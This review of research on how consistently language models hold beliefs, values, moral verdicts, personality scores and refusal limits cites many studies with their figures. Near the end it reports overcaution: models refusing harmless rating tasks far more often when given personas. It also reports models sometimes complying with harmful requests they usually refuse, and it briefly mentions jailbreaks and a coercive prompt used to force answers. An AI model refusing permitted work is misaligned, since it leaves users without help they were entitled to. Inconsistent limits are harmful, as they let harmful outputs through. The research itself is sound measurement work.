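A model may answer one wording of a question the same way every time but give a different answer when the question is reworded. Lunardi and colleagues tested this on their six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the original wording of each question and five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. They recorded each model's most probable answer instead of sampling one, so chance can't explain the differences between wordings.

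On average, the 34 models gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. They gave at least two different answers to the other 15% to 30%. They gave three different answers to only 1.6% to 4.8% of questions and chose all four options on fewer than 1%. A single differing answer makes a question count as inconsistent, as it did with the twelve templates that Hua and colleagues used.

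On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions, five did about the same and one did better. If rewording the questions only added random noise, we would expect the gains and losses to be closer to equal.

Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the original questions were in some models' training data and that those models partly memorised them. In that case, a model's knowledge of the answer would depend on the question's exact wording, which would make it a weak form of belief. As evidence, they note that drops in accuracy were more common on older benchmarks, whose questions have had more time to enter training data. But this correlation is weak (−0.33), rests on six benchmarks and is not statistically significant. Clumsy paraphrases could also lower accuracy, and Lunardi and colleagues say that people still need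 to check more of the paraphrases.

Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, probably because this group includes the very weak models that seem to pick the same option every time.

Asking the models to reason in writing didn't help much. Lunardi and colleagues had some of them reason through each question five times and took the majority answer. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%. The result may not carry over to newer models, which companies train to reason before they answer.

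The models in this study all date from 2024 or earlier, with Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B at the top. Faghih and colleagues still found many conflicting answers to paraphrases among newer models, but in *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing barely reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy.

### Adding text that nobody meant as an argument

In practice, a question often comes after a lot of other text, such as a book summary or web search results, that is still in the model's context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how such text affects a model's positions.

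The researchers first asked six models 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control, access to abortion and a ban on single-use plastics. The model had to support or oppose each statement. It then did one of two tasks. In the reading task, it received up to 80,000 words connected with a political or historical figure, from a collection that was half conservative and half progressive. In the research task, it searched for material itself and kept its notes. The researchers then asked the survey questions again.

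They also tested actions. The model had to complete a job by choosing among software tools, and each choice implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies some sympathy with veganism. GPT-5 mini judged which position the action reflected. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

| Model | Statements after reading | Statements after research | Actions after reading | Actions after research |
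|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

Every model changed its stated positions more after reading than after doing research. One reason may be that a long text by one author presents one view, while a web search turns up several. The models' actions changed too, though not always by a similar amount to their statements. After doing research, GPT-5 changed hardly any of its statements but about a tenth of its actions, so an operator who checked only its statements would have missed most of the change.

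The main results don't show how much answers normally vary between reruns, so the smaller shifts may be little more than that variation. Grok 4's 27.2% shift is harder to explain this way.

Geng and colleagues attribute the small shifts in GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 to a weaker ability to learn from long contexts. That explanation fits GPT-OSS-120B's result after reading, but DeepSeek's shift of 12.2% is barely below GPT-5's 13.5%. In four other models, shifts generally grew as the reading length rose from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens when the text was one of two conservative books, but with two progressive books the shifts came early or not at all. The researchers had picked these four books because the books produced observable changes, so the pattern may not hold for other texts.

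The models did not necessarily do anything wrong, since a person can reasonably change their mind after reading a whole book against gun control. But the user may have wanted only a summary, and has no reason to expect different answers about gun control afterwards. The study is also only indirect evidence about factual beliefs, because it concerns political positions, which mix facts with values.

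Deliberate argument had larger effects in the same study. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate with another model, and 72.7% when the other model used an information-based persuasion technique. These figures come from moral dilemmas and safety questions, so the gap between them and the reading results doesn't measure how much arguing adds.

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used plainer facts about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. For example, the city of Surat is in India. They wanted to know whether a model would still accept such a fact after reading claims that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some of these claims were fictional and probably familiar from training, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others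 were synthetic, with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

In the behavioural test, the researchers placed 100 fictional or 100 synthetic statements before a true one and asked the model whether the true one was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction if the model answered "true" without the added text but "false" or "neither" with it. Synthetic statements made the models retract up to 36.3% of their beliefs, and fictional statements made them retract considerably fewer.

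The representational test used the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those numbers, in this case whether a statement is true. Dies and colleagues trained one probe with only the true statements labelled as true, and a second with the synthetic statements labelled as true as well. Up to 32.7% of the true statements that the first probe classified as true were no longer classified as true by the second.

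The model stays the same throughout the test, so the 32.7% reflects a shift in the probe's dividing line rather than a change in the model. The activations for synthetic statements lie close to those for real facts, so relabelling one group disturbs the classification of the other. The activations for fictional statements lie further away. A plausible reason is that the training data contains plenty of text that treats Bikini Bottom as a cartoon setting, while Norminsk looks like any small town that rarely appears in the data.

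The behavioural result is the better evidence that unfamiliar claims can unsettle a model's beliefs about unrelated facts. Both percentages are worst cases, the highest found across sixteen open models and three subjects.

### How beliefs fit together

Suppose a model assigns the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo looks just as strong as the one about Paris, but it sits beside a claim that contradicts it. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use this example to introduce a score for how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs:

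$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ in } X \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements in } X}$$

Here $P$ is the belief, and $X$ contains every other statement that the model does not disbelieve, including those it neither believes nor disbelieves. $\Pr(P \mid x)$ is the probability of $P$ given $x$, and $t$ is the threshold above which a statement counts as believed. The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who called a belief stable only if its probability stayed above the threshold for every $x$. The graded version measures the share of statements in $X$ for which the probability stays above $t$.

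If a belief has a threshold of 0.40, and its probability given each of four other statements is 0.88, 0.75, 0.52 and 0.31, it stays above the threshold three times out of four, so its graded stability is 0.75. On Leitgeb's definition it would be unstable, because its probability falls below the threshold once.

The researchers get the probabilities from probes because a model's answers when asked for a probability can depend on the wording. For each statement, a probe gives the probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither". The researchers treat the model as believing the statement if "true" is the most probable, disbelieving it if "false" is, and taking no side if "neither" is. They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs, which can be little more than a third. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, they give the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and apply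 a probe trained on such sentences.

The study applied the method to 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. Beliefs about city locations were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for drugs. Belief strength alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same beliefs tended to be unusually fragile across models, although this may partly be because the models were tested with the same statements and probing method. Larger models did not reliably have more stable beliefs.

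The absolute scores depend on how the researchers estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$. In their main method, any probability that the probe assigns to "neither" counts against the belief. An alternative method that removes those cases gives a positively correlated ranking of beliefs but pushes most scores close to 1, so a score of 0.88 should be interpreted only relative to the main method.

A stability score is more useful if it predicts what a model does. Dies and colleagues therefore paired beliefs of similar strength but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times. After each challenge, they recorded how far the probability of the original answer had moved. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

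The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words, on a scale where 1 would be a complete reversal at every challenge. The 95% confidence interval lay wholly above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, and wholly below zero in one. The measure counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident under challenge would count as having moved. The direction of the result is fairly regular, but nobody could use the score to predict reliably which answer will change. Dies and colleagues warn against training models to maximise the score, because a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would score very well.

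Probabilities for related statements can also conflict in a way that is simple to check. Suppose a model puts the chance that a bill will pass this year at 0.7, and in a separate chat puts the chance that it will not pass at 0.5. One of the two must happen, so the probabilities should satisfy

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$$

but here they sum to 1.2. Someone who took both numbers as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1 whatever happened. Rerunning the questions wouldn't expose the problem if the model gave 0.7 and 0.5 every time.

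The smallest correction is to take 0.1 off each number, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dies and colleagues measure incoherence in a similar way, as the typical adjustment needed to make a set of probabilities consistent. They check the probabilities for $P$, for $x$ and for "Given x, P". One of their rules is that "Given x, P" can't be more likely than $P$, because in their three-valued logic "Given x, P" is true only when $P$ is true.

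In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs of statements obeyed all the rules exactly. But the typical adjustment was only 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for word meanings. Even a small adjustment can move a belief across the threshold and change its stability score. These errors are in the output of probes, and the probabilities a model states in a chat could be more coherent or less.

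A coherence check needs no answer key, so it can find faults in a forecast before the event happens, but it can't show that the forecast is good. A model that gave 0.5 to every event and 0.5 to its negation would pass the test above every time.

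## Do its values, moral judgments and personality stay the same?

When a model changes its answer to a factual question, a researcher can usually work out which answer was wrong. A change is harder to interpret when the question is about values, because such questions often have no agreed answer. Researchers have tested values (general priorities, such as security or independence), moral judgments (verdicts on particular cases) and personality (general tendencies, such as being anxious or outgoing).

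### Four kinds of value consistency

In 2024, Moore and colleagues tested whether models' answers stayed similar across paraphrases of one question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They used roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. On their scale, a perfectly consistent model scores 0, and one that swings completely between support and opposition scores about 0.46.

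Large models were fairly consistent. Across related questions on American topics, Llama 3 had an average inconsistency score of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants. Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, a topic on which people were also less consistent.

The comparison with people favours the models, though, because Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option but had only a single answer from each person. A model that moves from 60% support to 40% is scored as nearly unchanged, while a person whose opinion shifts by the same amount may switch from yes to no. Using probabilities may also help explain why base models, which have had no post-training, scored as more consistent than the assistants built from them. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options every time looks consistent even though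 it favours none of them.

### Comparing the order of values

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 21 models expressed the same values after conversations on different topics. Each model chatted about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess with a copy of itself that played a user, then filled in a questionnaire that scores ten values. The researchers compared the answers using two measures borrowed from psychology. Both are based on the order of the scores, which psychologists often care about more than the exact scores.

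Within-individual stability, which psychologists call ipsative stability, is the correlation between the orders in which one respondent ranks its values on two occasions. One common formula is Spearman's:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of values and $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks. Suppose a model ranks five values after two chats:

| Value | Rank after grammar | Rank after chess | $d^2$ |
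|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Independence | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tradition | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Power | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. An identical order would give 1 and a reversed order −1. The measure uses only the order of the values, not the size of the gaps. The correlation would therefore be 1 if every score fell by a point, but a tiny change can alter it by swapping two values that are almost tied.

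Rank-order stability uses the same arithmetic to compare several respondents on one value. Kovač and colleagues tested it by having the models play Tolkien characters and real people. If a model scores higher on benevolence as Gandalf than as Gimli after a chat about jokes, it should still do so after a chat about chess.

The steadiest model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, had a within-individual stability of 0.84 when it was not given a persona. Its rank-order stability was only 0.43 when it played Tolkien characters and 0.50 when it played real people, even though only the topic of conversation changed. Studies of people found higher rank-order stability over periods of years, at 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28.

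Mixtral's role-play got worse in longer conversations. Rank-order stability measures how consistently the characters rank relative to one another. It fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as the simulated conversation grew from 3 to 43 messages, but each character's own order of values stayed about as steady as before. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters drifted toward one shared profile, which can explain both results. As the differences between characters become very small, their ranking depends largely on chance, even though each character's values remain steady.

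Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, also found a strong default in models' moral judgments. They had seven models rate moral statements on a six-point scale while playing 200 random personas, which varied in age, religion, occupation and other traits. Around 90% of the ratings for statements about harm and fairness fell on two neighbouring points, compared with 62 to 68% for statements about loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Lee and colleagues liken this inertia to the finding that models' preferences can fit a utility function, a single scale that ranks outcomes.

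They support the claim with correlations above 0.99 between three separate sets of personas. But these are correlations between averages, and averages over 200 random personas would match closely even if individual answers varied a great deal. Stronger evidence is that the values ranked in nearly the same order with personas as without them, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. Shuffling the questionnaire had a larger effect in one of their comparisons. Harm fell from first to second of five moral concerns, purity rose to first, and group loyalty dropped from third to last, a rank correlation of 0.6. Although this ranking has only five items, it is odd that question order would affect it more than the persona does.

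### Forced choices and free answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, asked whether such questionnaires suit models at all. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places respondents on an economic scale and a social scale.

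Without an instruction to pick an option, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant gave none for about a quarter of the propositions. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. Most earlier studies had therefore added an instruction to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several, including one stating that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose.

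The study then compared how GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model responded to forced multiple choice and to requests for free text, such as a blog post. It used ten wordings for each format and took the majority position. GPT-3.5 reversed its position between formats on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. The free-text answers were generally further to the right economically and more libertarian.

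All these reversals went from agreement to disagreement. If the models had no fixed politics, some should have gone the other way, so the format probably influenced the answers. Multiple choice may encourage agreement, or essay writing may encourage disagreement (in 200 free answers that people checked, 79% disagreed). The political shift could then be a side effect of how the test words its propositions, since a model that rejects more pro-authority statements will look more libertarian. The free answers were also partly constrained, because the prompts asked for a clear stance.

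Rewording also changed answers within each format. With multiple choice, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 propositions across the ten wordings, and Mistral to 14. Moore and colleagues found much better agreement across wordings and formats, but they mostly tested larger models.

### Everyday moral dilemmas

People who want moral advice usually describe a situation and ask who was wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested models on such questions in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users describe a conflict and readers decide who is at fault. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B to choose between blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, and asking for more information.

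Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post:

- Three had surface edits. They removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather.
- Two changed the point of view. One retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's language and ended with "Am I at fault?"
- Six added persuasion, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

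Two people checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. The altered posts yielded 129,156 judgments. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the answer procedure on a smaller sample. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt, or sent the post alone and let the model answer freely. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped, except in the second column, which gives the percentage of posts on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict.

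| Model | Reruns | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation first | System prompt | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55 |

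Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of about 4% to 13% for reruns. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the surface flips as largely noise, but they treat the 24.3% flip rate for changes in point of view as a real effect.

The flip rate and the rerun figure aren't quite comparable, because the researchers counted a flip when one new verdict differed from the majority of three earlier ones. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts on a post, and a model gives the less common one with probability $p$. The chance that three runs don't all match is $3p(1-p)$. When $p$ is small, this is about $3p$, while the chance that a fourth run differs from the majority is only about $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.5. Random variation alone should therefore produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the rerun figure, or roughly 2.8%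 to 5.5% overall.

On this estimate, noise explains between a third and three quarters of the surface flips. It could explain all of DeepSeek's, but for GPT-4.1 the noise floor would be at most 2.6%, well below the 7.3% that flipped. Noise explains less than a quarter of the point-of-view flips for the four models together.

Much of that effect may not be due to point of view. The original posts were already in the first person, yet the first-person rewrite still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, against 27.3% for the third-person one, so most of the change came with the removal of the forum's language. Readers of that forum mostly side with the narrator, and a post in its style may lead a model to do the same. The evaluation prompts also differed by format, which may account for some flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that a retelling can subtly change how intentional an act seems, which is morally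 relevant.

Persuasion is also hard to class as irrelevant, since other people's opinions can be weak evidence. Some attempts at it backfired. Across all posts, adding self-justification by the narrator increased blame of the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea when caffeine gave her severe anxiety, and most of the models blamed no one. After an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

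According to the study's abstract, the answer procedure matters more than any other factor. That is less certain than the table suggests, because the procedure figures come from 100 unaltered posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of posts whose verdicts would flip easily under any change. Still, moving the same instructions to the system prompt flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, far above its noise floor.

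The 55% for free answers needs more caution because a model had to sort each answer into one of the five verdicts, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of answers. They agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the answer blamed the narrator. The change was still large on that simpler question. Models put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2% of the standard verdicts but 9.2% of the free answers, and they reached no verdict in about a fifth of the free answers.

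### Instant and thinking modes

Reasoning did not eliminate the inconsistency. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on the same sample, the models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts. Verdicts agreed less across procedures when the models rechecked their conclusions in their reasoning traces. This is probably because those dilemmas were harder, as different models tended to recheck on the same ones.

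A cleaner comparison is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with five frontier models and 100 scenarios, including trolley problems and policy questions such as predictive policing. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict three times in each mode and named the ethical theory that best fitted its answer. The table compares the majority answers in the two modes.

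| Model | Verdict changed | Named theory changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

In every model, thinking changed the stated moral theory more often than the verdict. A model that calls the same verdict utilitarian in one mode and duty-based in the other is consistent in its answer but not in its justification. The differences between models are harder to interpret, because Qwen wrote about 80 times as much reasoning as Claude. Rerunning a model in the same mode also changed its verdict on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, although majority votes remove some of that noise.

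Over all 100 scenarios, agreement between the models was almost the same in instant and thinking modes. Madur reports that on 21 disputed scenarios, thinking raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But he chose those scenarios because the models disagreed about them in instant mode. Some of that disagreement was presumably chance, in which case a second measurement would show more agreement even without thinking.

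Every model gave the same verdict to both wordings of at least 9 of the 10 paraphrased scenarios, whichever mode it was in. Ten pairs can support only weak conclusions, because a model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still have about a 6% chance of giving consistent verdicts on all ten. Claude and DeepSeek each fell by only one pair, from 10 to 9, with thinking on. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's drop from three inconsistent cases to one on the ten scenarios that Madur repeated with different demographic details.

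### Personality questionnaires

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues published a much larger test, PERSIST, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026). They gave 25 open models, with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, two standard questionnaires with 71 items in total. One measures five broad traits, such as agreeableness, and the other measures narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. The models rated each item from 1 to 5. The researchers shuffled the items into 250 orders, wrote 100 rewordings of each item, and collected more than two million responses.

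The main tests used a temperature of zero and presented the items one at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still in the context. The order can then affect a rating only through that earlier text. Without this history, shuffling the items no longer added any variation, so the apparent sensitivity to order is an effect of the model's own previous answers.

Larger models gave steadier ratings, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3, which Tosato and colleagues call substantial. If a model rates an item 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other, the standard deviation is 0.3. That much variation would matter in a precise measurement of personality, but few users would notice it. The researchers point out that some of the steadiness of large models may be a ceiling effect, because these models choose more extreme ratings and so have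 less room to vary.

Conversation history made models under 50 billion parameters less consistent and larger ones more consistent. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the larger group, which contained only four models. A signed-rank test on four models can't produce a p-value below 0.125, so the paper's signed-rank test must have used individual items as the observations. The result is good evidence about those four models but weak evidence about large models in general. In the same four models, rewording the items added more variation than shuffling them did, while the smaller models showed no clear difference.

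Reasoning made the ratings less consistent in most of the models tested, which for this part included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes different justifications on different runs, which lead it to different ratings. They had to raise the temperature to 0.6 for this test because reasoning models work badly at zero. A long reasoning trace involves many more random draws than a single-digit rating, so some of the added inconsistency might also appear in identical reruns.

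The researchers also rewrote the items to suit a language model, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The ratings varied just as much, so questions about human moods are not the main cause of the variation. A better-worded questionnaire may still fail to measure anything that affects what a model does.

### Do the answers predict conduct?

Kovač and colleagues compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour by having them play Tolkien characters and decide how many of ten coins to give a beggar. In the steadier models, characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more and those who scored higher on power gave less. But the correlation with benevolence was below 0.3 even in Mixtral, so the scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in giving. The study used older models, fictional roles and imaginary coins.

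For comparison with newer models, Geng and colleagues tracked both stated positions and actions in their 2025 experiment on reading and research. If we rank the six models by how much their statements changed and by how much their actions changed, the rank correlation is 0.43 after reading and 0.54 after research. With six models, either figure could easily be due to chance.

However, Tosato and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 and 2025 as support for a link between models' self-reports and their behaviour, and one that disputes the validity of personality tests for models. At least two of the four concern models' descriptions of particular learned behaviours or decisions. A model might describe those accurately and still give unhelpful answers when asked whether it is "depressed, blue".

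### Unstable values or poor instruments?

These results could mean that models have unstable values, or that the tests don't measure values. If the tests don't measure values, we can learn little about a model's values from its unstable scores.

The one-way reversals on the political test and the effects of shuffling favour the second reading. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) also supports it. In people, some values tend to go together and others conflict, so someone who cares a lot about dominating others is unlikely to score high on benevolence. With plain instructions, the models' answers did not resemble those of a human population, but they came close to the human pattern when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value. A questionnaire may therefore measure the character that the prompt calls for.

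Poor questionnaires can't be the whole explanation, because the instability also appears without them. Kovač and colleagues checked whether the same characters stayed the most generous after different chats, and the best model's rank-order stability was only 0.31. The Reddit posts are close to what users really ask. When edits to those posts flipped a model's verdict, 58% of the flips changed its judgment of whether the narrator was to blame at all.

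The instability is also uneven. Models are steadier on women's rights than on euthanasia, on harm than on authority, and on posts where the other party is plainly at fault than on posts where nobody is. There is no obvious reason why a test that measured nothing would produce this pattern, although ceiling effects could produce some of it. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models have a stable position on some questions, while on others each answer is more like a draw from a range of opinions. This fits the evidence better than either simple reading. Post-training gives a model a default assistant character, but that character may have no settled view on euthanasia, in which case the question's wording and format have more influence on the answer.

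Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where people will use them and limiting any claim about values to that setting. If a company's users describe their quarrels in their own words, the company can better estimate how often its model will tell users they are at fault by letting the model answer freely in tests than by forcing it to choose a verdict.

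## Do its limits on what it will do stay the same?

A model's limits can fail when it accepts a request it normally declines or declines one it normally accepts. For example, a chatbot that normally refuses to write threatening letters might write one, which somebody may then receive. It might also refuse a medication question it would normally answer, leaving a patient without an answer.

Developers often report an average refusal rate, which doesn't show whether a model refuses the same requests each time. Suppose two models, Fir and Oak, are repeatedly given the same 100 harmful requests, and each refuses 90% of the time. Fir always refuses the same 90 requests and answers the other ten. Oak has a 10% chance of answering any of the 100 requests each time it is asked.

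| | Fir | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that two runs of one request differ, averaged over all requests | 0% | 18% |
| Requests answered at least once in 20 runs | 10 | about 88 |
| Requests refused in all 20 runs | 90 | about 12 |

If a test sends each request once, Oak will answer about ten of them, but a second test will mostly find different ones, while Fir will answer the same ten both times. Similarly, a 10% refusal rate on harmless requests may mean that a few users can never get help with their problem, or that every user occasionally has to ask again.

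### Repeating harmful requests

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four small open models, once for every combination of four temperatures, from 0 to 1, and five random seeds. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 32% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, drew replies with different labels across the 20 runs.

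A request counted as inconsistent if even one of its 20 replies had a different label from the rest. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label on only 14.3% of the requests. A single run picked at random matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for three runs and 97.8% for ten.

Larsen compared all four models using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, which lowered Llama's figure from 32% to 27.3%. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of requests whose label changed.

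| Model | Replies that were refusals | All 20 runs | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |

Qwen 3 refused most often but had the highest share of changed labels, while Gemma 3 refused least often and had the lowest share. A higher refusal rate therefore did not mean that a model's limits were more predictable.

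Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average share of changed labels from 7.8% to 19.4%. The changes at temperature 0 came from the hardware or the judge. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 came from the judge, because in each case the five replies were identical but the judge labelled them differently.

Both judges labelled the replies from two models and agreed on 89.1% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.62). Most were plain refusals, which are easy to agree on. Claude labelled 2,915 replies as compliance and the Llama judge 1,955, but they agreed on only 1,417. When Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with changed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns that this doesn't isolate the judges' errors, because the filter also removes borderline replies in which the model itself may have wavered.

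Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as refusal, the average share of requests with a changed label falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, which is the more useful figure for someone mainly worried about full compliance.

Consistency varied greatly with the type of request. For 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies matched, but this happened with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. In the main analysis of Llama, roughly 125 requests fell below this threshold, and the copyright requests would account for 100 of them. Adding the other categories brings the total above 125, so either the two analyses used different labels or some requests belong to two categories. Still, much of the measured instability seems to involve questions where the limit itself is unclear, such as how much of a book a model may reproduce.

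### What researchers have tested on newer models

The newest models in Larsen's study date from 2025, and none has more than 12 billion parameters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides some evidence about larger models. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then repeated each refused prompt four times, except those in the most harmful group.

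This second round covered about 4,500 refusals. In at least 399 cases, or 9%, the model refused on some of the four repeats but not on others. The number of these cases per model ranged from 9 to 144.

These models look steadier than Larsen's, but four runs reveal less inconsistency than 20 runs do. Oak would sometimes answer and sometimes refuse only 34% of requests in four runs, compared with 88% in 20. The two studies also used different prompts. Jordan did not repeat the most harmful requests, where a lapse would matter most, so the results don't show how steady these models are on them.

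Comparing versions raises another problem, because companies sometimes change a model's limits on purpose. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card (its published safety report) on two models released in November 2026. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's limits) had weakened. If a new version refuses something the old one accepted, the company may have intended the change.

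### Personas and refusals of harmless requests

A model sometimes refuses a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one or touches on a sensitive subject. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assigning the model a persona makes this more likely. The study ran 16 open models at temperature zero, with nine wordings of each task and 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is.

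The models refused 1.4% of the logic items, 5.6% of the politeness items and 14.7% of the offensiveness items. A persona might reasonably change how offensive a model rates a text, but it is hard to see why it should change whether the model gives a rating at all. The table shows refusal rates on the offensiveness task for the five models where personas made the most notable difference. The rates without a persona are calculated from the differences that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues report.

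| Model | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 17.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% | 0.02% |

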